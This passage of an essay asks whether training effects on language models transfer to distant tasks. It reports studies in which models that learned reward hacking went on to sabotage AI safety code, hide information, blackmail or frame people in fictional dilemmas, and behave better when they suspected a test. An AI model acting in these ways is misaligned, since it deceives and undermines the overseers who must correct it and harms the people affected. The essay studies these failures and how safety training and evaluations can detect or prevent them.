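Anthropic found a larger gap of this kind in a November 2025 study led by Monte MacDiarmid. The study looked at reward hacking, where a model earns a reward without doing the task, for instance by making a broken program appear to pass its tests. The researchers gave a model information about such tricks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where the tricks worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse on tests unrelated to cheating. When asked to help with code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

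Anthropic then gave the model standard safety training based on chat conversations. The model then behaved well on tests that resembled chats, but it remained misaligned on agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools and takes many steps by itself. More varied safety training worked better, as did inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this exercise. The model still cheats, but the cheating no longer implies that it is the sort of model that breaks rules.

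Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main result with a Llama model and 103 coding problems. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, and inoculation prompting prevented this. They cite another replication in which inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit. Wang and colleagues had also trained a model that cheated on real coding tasks, and found more deception and sabotage of oversight but no broad misalignment. Cheating on tests is fairly close to deceiving an overseer, so the Wang result looks like nearer transfer than Anthropic's.

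### Training against scheming

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported a more hopeful result in September 2025. They wanted to reduce covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from a user or secretly breaking a rule. They taught two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, a short set of principles against deception and trained them to reason about these before acting. They then ran 26 tests that differed from the training and covered more than 180 situations.

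| Model | Covert actions before (%) | Covert actions after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13 | 0.4 |
| o4-mini | 8.7 | 0.3 |

Taken at face value, these numbers show strong transfer of good conduct. But some serious failures remained, and after training the models mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers edited this reasoning to check whether it affected the models' behaviour. Covert actions became rarer when they edited it to describe the situation as a test, and more common when they edited it to describe the situation as real. They therefore couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising tests.

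### Teaching the reasons

In 2026 Anthropic tested whether a model learns more from the reasons for good conduct than from examples of it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used three fictional dilemmas in which a model can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something of this sort 22 per cent of the time. The researchers fine-tuned it on several sets of conversations:

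| Training conversations | Misaligned actions (%) |
|---|---|
| No further training | 22 |
| Similar dilemmas, with good actions | 15 |
| Similar dilemmas, with good actions and ethical reasoning | 3 |
| Advice to users with dilemmas of their own, first draft | 19 |
| Advice to users with dilemmas of their own, rewritten | About 1 |

The first two training sets closely resemble the test, so they are cases of near transfer. Training on the good actions achieved surprisingly little. In the advice conversations, a user faces the dilemma and Claude only discusses it, so this training is further from the test. It also needed only about 3 million tokens to achieve a result similar to that from 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test.

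The first-draft advice works as an active control. It covered the same kinds of problem in the same format, but training on it barely changed the result. For the last version, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how it wants Claude to behave, so the improvement must come from something in the rewritten answers. Kutasov and colleagues plausibly attribute it to the ethical reasoning, but the rewriting probably improved the answers in other ways too. They could test this by having Claude improve the answers as much as possible without adding reasons.

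The model trained on advice also did best in a broader automated audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the test lowered the test score but did not reduce misaligned behaviour in the audit. An earlier result shows how narrow the effects of safety training can be. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one of the dilemmas when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The stories weren't about blackmail, but together with the documents they lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning on safety tasks.

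Anthropic researchers tested the role of reasons more directly with a harmless example. They first trained models on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences by one of two values, then trained all the models on those same preferences. The models applied whichever value they had read about to subjects such as art and transport, and did so across all four seeds. Since the later training was the same, the difference must come from the explanations. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that, in the same project, explanations also worked better than lists of rules, which models sometimes reinterpreted to justify harmful behaviour. But the project covered only one form of misalignment and did not test whether the effect survives reinforcement learning.

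Jose and Stastny found a case where explanations failed. They trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model repeated this view in answers to many kinds of question and defended it in debate. After it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. On a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, the four runs with the documents scored from 0.37 to 0.55, and the five runs without them scored from 0.25 to 0.36. If the documents made no difference, the chance of those four runs having the four highest scores would be 1 in 126.

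They suggest that documents can create a new association, as with the cheese, but are less effective at replacing an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. This would also fit Anthropic's success with the constitution, which mostly builds on ideas of good conduct the model already has.

### What a safety score measures

Task impurity affects safety tests too. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues combined each model's scores on standard benchmarks into one measure of general capability, then checked how strongly safety benchmark scores correlated with it. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A model can do better on TruthfulQA just by knowing more, so a developer who trained a larger model could report progress on honesty without having worked on it. Other safety benchmarks, including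 some on bias, correlated much less with capability.

Some later work has improved on this. Domingues and colleagues measure capability alongside misalignment and flag any model that loses more than 5 points. But many safety tests still lack basic information. Gupta and colleagues found that, of the nine safety benchmarks in Bean's review of 445 benchmarks, four didn't define what they were measuring and eight had no human scores for comparison.

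The second impurity, a model's suspicion that it is in a test, is harder to deal with. Suppose a model suspects a test in 40 per cent of cases and always behaves well when it does. Otherwise it misbehaves 20 per cent of the time. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is

0.4 × 0% + 0.6 × 20% = 12%

Suppose that training changes the model's conduct only by making it suspect a test in 95 per cent of cases. The measured rate falls to 0.05 × 20% = 1%. That would look like a great success, but the model is no safer when it believes a situation is real.

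Real models sometimes suspect that they are being tested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that in about 29 per cent of transcripts, Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test. The share was higher in scenarios about resisting shutdown and in tasks that gave the model a lot of autonomy, where its conduct matters most.

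A model may consider whether it is being tested without believing that it is, and a model that does suspect a test may behave well for other reasons. Apollo Research (2026) warns that more capable models will probably be better at hiding such suspicions. Researchers who claim transfer should at least report how often the model suspected a test before and after training, and compare its behavior in the cases where it did not.

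### Robustness to new disturbances

The claim about robustness has a longer history in image recognition. In 2020 Rohan Taori and colleagues tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. Some conditions were artificial, such as added blur or noise. Others were natural, such as new photographs that someone had collected in a slightly different way. Better classifiers usually do better on everything, so the researchers measured

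effective robustness = accuracy on changed images − accuracy expected from the standard score

For example, suppose classifiers that score 75 per cent on the standard photographs usually score 63 per cent on the new ones. A classifier trained on blurred images that scores 75 and 64 per cent has an effective robustness of 1 point. Another scores 80 and 68 per cent. If the trend predicts 68, its effective robustness is zero, even though it is more accurate on the new photographs than the first.

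Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial changes in images gave models little or no robustness to natural ones. Training on larger and more varied sets of images helped only in some cases.

By 2025 the old tests had become hard to interpret because models were training on huge collections of web images, many of them already blurred or badly compressed. Fanfei Li and colleagues created LAION-C, which uses six distortions unlikely to appear in such collections. The test was difficult for many current models, but the best ones matched or beat the best human observers. Training on a wide range of images thus seems to help with some disturbances that were absent from the training data. This differs from the claim Taori tested, because these models did not improve by practising on one disturbance.

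The 2026 work on language models suggests the same. Li, Dai and colleagues made trivial changes to eight questions, keeping their meaning, and put them to models with emergent misalignment. The harmfulness of the answers, scored from 0 to 100, varied by 52 to 74 points on average, depending on the model, so good behaviour on one wording was weak evidence of good behaviour on another. In Anthropic's experiments, adding tool descriptions to some chat-based safety training produced a small but significant improvement on agentic tests, although the model never needed the tools. Varied training data seems to improve robustness more than extra practice against one problem.

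### Removing hacking from the training data

Developers can also try to make a model safer by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. This works only if the model doesn't gain the same ability through transfer from the rest of the data. Suppose a developer trains two versions of a new model, one with material on cyberattacks and one without. On a hacking test, the first version scores 80 per cent and the second scores 70, still well above the 30 per cent scored by the developer's previous model.

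The filtered version has 40 of the 50 points of improvement over the previous model, despite being trained without the material. This may be because finding weaknesses in programs takes much the same knowledge as writing or repairing programs. If so, this is fairly near transfer, and the developer can't remove hacking ability by filtering alone while keeping the model good at programming.

But we can't tell from the scores how much of the remaining ability came from transfer. Some material on cyberattacks may have slipped through the filter, and the developer may have replaced what she removed with more ordinary code. The comparison with the previous model is even weaker evidence, because a model can do badly on a hacking test for reasons other than filtering. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government institutes found Kimi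 K3, a model from China's Moonshot, well behind leading American models at exploiting software flaws. The article suggests that distillation, in which a model learns from another model's answers, may be the reason. A better test of filtering would replace the cyberattack material with text unrelated to computing and repeat both runs with several seeds.

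## Which lessons carry over from people to models

A sceptic could use the bilingual debate to dismiss most claims of far transfer in language models. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. In people, a plausible mechanism and many positive studies failed to establish that bilingualism improves mental control in general.
2. The evidence for far transfer in models has the same weaknesses.
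3. Claims about models therefore deserve the same discount.

The first premise is true if "failed to establish" doesn't mean "disproved". Most pooled estimates of the bilingual advantage are close to zero after correction for publication bias, but some meta-analyses still find a small advantage on certain tasks. The debate is also a single case, and sceptics cite it because the evidence for the claim turned out to be weak, although brain training has a similar record.

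The conclusion could mean either that we should trust weak studies of models less, or that we should expect less transfer before seeing any studies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes a test by the philosopher Paul Bartha that helps separate the two. The test requires a clear connection between the shared features and the conclusion in the familiar case, and no critical difference that breaks that connection in the new case. Counting similarities isn't enough. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have life because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, but turning on an axis has no obvious connection with being alive.

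Small samples, unmatched groups and selective reporting produce false positives in studies of both people and models, so model studies with these faults deserve the same distrust as weak studies of bilinguals. The bilingual findings justify expecting less far transfer in models only if whatever limited transfer in bilinguals also limits it in models.

### How similar is the evidence?

Researchers who study models have a large advantage over those who study bilingualism, who can't randomly assign babies to bilingual homes. With models, researchers can copy a base model, randomly assign the copies to different training, and repeat each run with new seeds.

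*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* reports an experiment in which some models spent 500 steps on meaningless nested brackets before ordinary pretraining, while control models spent those steps on ordinary text. The models trained on brackets did better in 10 of 12 combinations of model size and corpus, by about 1 point on average over ten language benchmarks. This is far transfer, though the effect is small and most combinations had only one run.

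The researchers could also test the mechanism. Earlier work had proposed that brackets teach a model something about grammar, but grammar scores improved consistently in only one of the 12 combinations, while the ability to repeat a list of nouns from earlier in a text improved consistently in seven. They therefore suggested that brackets teach a model to find a particular earlier item. Two other artificial tasks that require this also raised benchmark scores by about 1 point. A task that only requires noticing whether a token has appeared before lowered them by 7.2 points.

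Bialystok also changed her proposed mechanism when the evidence went against it, but here the benefit of the brackets had already held up against an active control. The new explanation still has to predict results for tasks that nobody has tried.

Few researchers can afford to repeat their runs at full scale, however, and results can vary considerably from run to run. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy varied greatly across eight seeds in models with 1.3 billion parameters. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's fine-tuning experiments, the variation between runs was about twice the error from the choice of questions, the only error most papers report.

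Outsiders often can't check what a model trained on, either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, and the average was about 41 out of 100. Training data was among the areas they were most secretive about, and no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. A researcher who fine-tunes one of these companies' models on code may have no way to find out how much code the model had already been trained on.

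Companies also have a commercial interest in announcing that their training improves everything. They have a reason to check whether it does, since a false belief about the effects of training on code could waste an expensive pretraining run, but that gives them no reason to publish their failures.

Academic researchers have similar incentives. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a review of 82 papers that applied machine learning to the equations of fluid flow. Of these, 93 per cent claimed to outperform traditional methods, and 79 per cent of those claims relied on weak baselines. The paper also cites a comparison in psychology, where 96 per cent of ordinary papers reported positive results, compared with 44 per cent of registered reports. Researchers may choose riskier ideas for registered reports, so selective publication probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

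### Tests that leak into training

Leaked tests are a problem the bilingual research didn't have, because speaking two languages doesn't give anyone the answers to a flanker task. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers gave each of four public base models a test question and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, with the answers.

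| Model | HumanEval problems reproduced | GSM8K problems reproduced | Average score on 20 benchmarks | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 9.1% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

The correction moved ERNIE from first place to last. This is harsh, because ERNIE could probably have solved some of the leaked problems without having seen them.

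Several of the studies of code and reinforcement learning used HumanEval or GSM8K. Comparing a trained model with its own base model doesn't rule out memorization as the source of a gain, since the training may just make stored answers easier to recall.

Reworded copies of test questions are harder to detect than exact copies. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that training on reworded copies raised accuracy on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, by up to 22 points, while accuracy on a control benchmark stayed flat. If a new training set happened to contain such copies, the gain could easily be mistaken for transfer. The paper therefore recommends reporting results on a control benchmark from the same field.

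So the second premise is true of many studies but not all. A comparison of released models with one score each deserves about as much suspicion as an early Simon task experiment, and much more than an experiment that uses identical copies of a model, an active control, several seeds and fresh test questions.

### Would the same causes limit transfer in models?

One general reason to expect more transfer in models than in people is that a model uses largely the same parameters for every task, so training on one thing can change how it does everything else. Emergent misalignment shows how widely such a change can spread. But shared parameters don't guarantee that the change will be an improvement, or that related skills will improve together. For example, reinforcement learning in one programming language did little to improve a Llama model's performance in others.

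Paap and Majoubi offer three explanations for the lack of a bilingual advantage, and each needs checking separately.

Education, music and exercise may all improve executive function, but each new experience may add less than the last. Suppose a child starts at 50 on a scale that ends at 100, and each experience closes 30 per cent of the remaining gap. The first adds 15 points and the fifth adds fewer than 4, so if bilingualism comes fifth, its effect will be hard to detect.

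This has a clear counterpart in models, because a pretraining corpus contains many kinds of text. In Aryabumi and colleagues' study, models pretrained with code had an early lead in reasoning, but most of it disappeared after every model had a final stage of training that included some code.

But dilution doesn't always happen. When the researchers raised the share of mathematics in one corpus from 1.3 to 17 per cent, the benefit of bracket training barely changed, going from 1.9 to 2.0 points, even though the nested structure in mathematics might have made the brackets redundant. The benefit fell to 0.2 points when they removed the web text, which suggests that it depends on having ordinary language in the corpus.

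Paap and Majoubi's ceiling is a limit on the ability itself, but models often reach the limit of the test first. ERNIE originally scored 100 per cent on HumanEval, so no further training could have raised its score, but a developer can switch to a harder test.

The second explanation, heritability, doesn't carry over to models. Paap and Majoubi cite the twin study that put the heritability of general executive function at 99 per cent, and a study of Texan twins and triplets aged 8 to 15 that put it at 100 per cent. A language model has no genes, and its parameters are random before training, so nearly everything it can do comes from training.

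A model's closest equivalent to inheritance is its base model. Even if the choice of base model explained 99 per cent of the variation in scores across a group of very different models, fine-tuning them all in the same way could still have raised every score by 3 points. Paap and Majoubi similarly concede that an activity which benefits everyone adds little to the differences between people.

Some researchers acknowledge that bilingualism might help only people with certain genes. Similarly, some training helps only certain base models, as training with random rewards did.

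The third explanation is that fluent bilinguals keep their languages apart automatically, so using two languages no longer exercises general control. If so, any advantage should be largest while people are still learning their second language and fade as they become fluent.

Something similar can happen in reinforcement learning. Once a model gets every answer to a problem right, GRPO has no above-average answers to reinforce, so the model learns nothing more from that problem. The model may also have learned a strategy that works only on that task. But it doesn't lose what it has learned just because a task has become easy. In the bracket study, after 100 billion tokens of ordinary training, models with 3 billion parameters that had trained on brackets were still more than 1 point ahead of models that had skipped them.

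A developer could look for this effect by testing the checkpoints saved during training. If the effect limits transfer, scores on distant tasks should rise early and then fall while the trained skill keeps improving.

### What the solved ciphers show

Current models are so capable that doubts about transfer may seem out of date. In autumn 2026, people used general-purpose models to solve dozens of historical ciphers, according to *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times. Carter Church, an engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to read an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours, and needed to learn very little about code-breaking. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) adds that the model worked from one blurry scan and both transcribed the symbols and broke the code, which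 are normally jobs for different specialists.

Nobody had fully read the letter before, so the model can't have memorised the solution. This is strong evidence that its training as a whole generalises to new problems, but doesn't show which part was responsible. The model had probably seen a great deal of French, military history, cryptography and computer code, and any of these could have been essential or made no difference. Church thinks AI mostly contributes persistence, which may come more from practice at long tasks than from training on any particular subject.

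In both people and models, a skill alone doesn't show which part of their training produced it. A woman who speaks Welsh and English, plays the cello and has a physics degree may be good at solving ciphers, but we can't tell from this whether the Welsh helped. With models, a developer could test whether code helps by training one model with code and another with the same amount of other text, then giving both the same unsolved ciphers and counting the failures as well as the successes.

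Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps a list of unsolved ciphers, says that most of them have been cracked with AI since mid-September. He expects some of the rest to stay unsolved for years because there is less data relevant to them. If he is right, even very capable models depend on how much relevant data they have for a problem.

### Combining a prior belief with a weak study

How much a positive result should change someone's mind also depends on what they believed before. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) cites John Ioannidis's 2005 argument that many published findings will be false under plausible assumptions about prior odds, statistical power and researchers' freedom to choose their analysis.

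Suppose two developers read a study in which training on code improved a model's score on logic puzzles. The first has the bilingual debate in mind and had given code a 10 per cent chance of producing a real gain of 3 points. The second thinks people are a poor guide to models and had given it 50 per cent. To keep things simple, both assume that the only alternative is no gain at all. Bayes' theorem gives the updated probability:

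new probability = (p × a) / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here p is the prior probability that the gain is real, a is the chance of a positive result if it is real, and b is the chance of a positive result if it isn't.

The study trained one model with code and one without. Scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the questions and answers add an error of 0.5 points. The researchers allowed only for the second error, so they counted any gain above about 1 point as significant. If that were the only error, a would be almost 100 per cent and b would be 2.5 per cent. With the variation between runs included, a is 76 per cent and b is 37 per cent. The first developer's new probability is then 0.076 / (0.076 + 0.333), or 19 per cent.

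| Positive result | Prior of 10% | Prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One run of each kind, taken at face value | 82% | 98% |
| One run of each kind, allowing for variation between runs | 19% | 67% |
| The same, but the better of two experiments | 15% | 61% |
| Five runs of each kind, analysed correctly | 73% | 96% |

The bilingual case gives both developers a good reason to use the second or third row instead of the first. It is a much weaker reason to start with a prior of 10 per cent instead of 50, because only some of the explanations for the human result have a counterpart in models. The prior should depend mostly on evidence about models, and it will differ from one claim to another.

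The choice of prior also matters less as the evidence improves. A second positive study with five runs of each kind would raise the first developer's estimate to 98 per cent and the second's to almost 100.

Null results from weak studies deserve the same caution. If the study with one run of each kind had found no significant gain, the second developer should still have put the chance that a real gain existed at 28 per cent.
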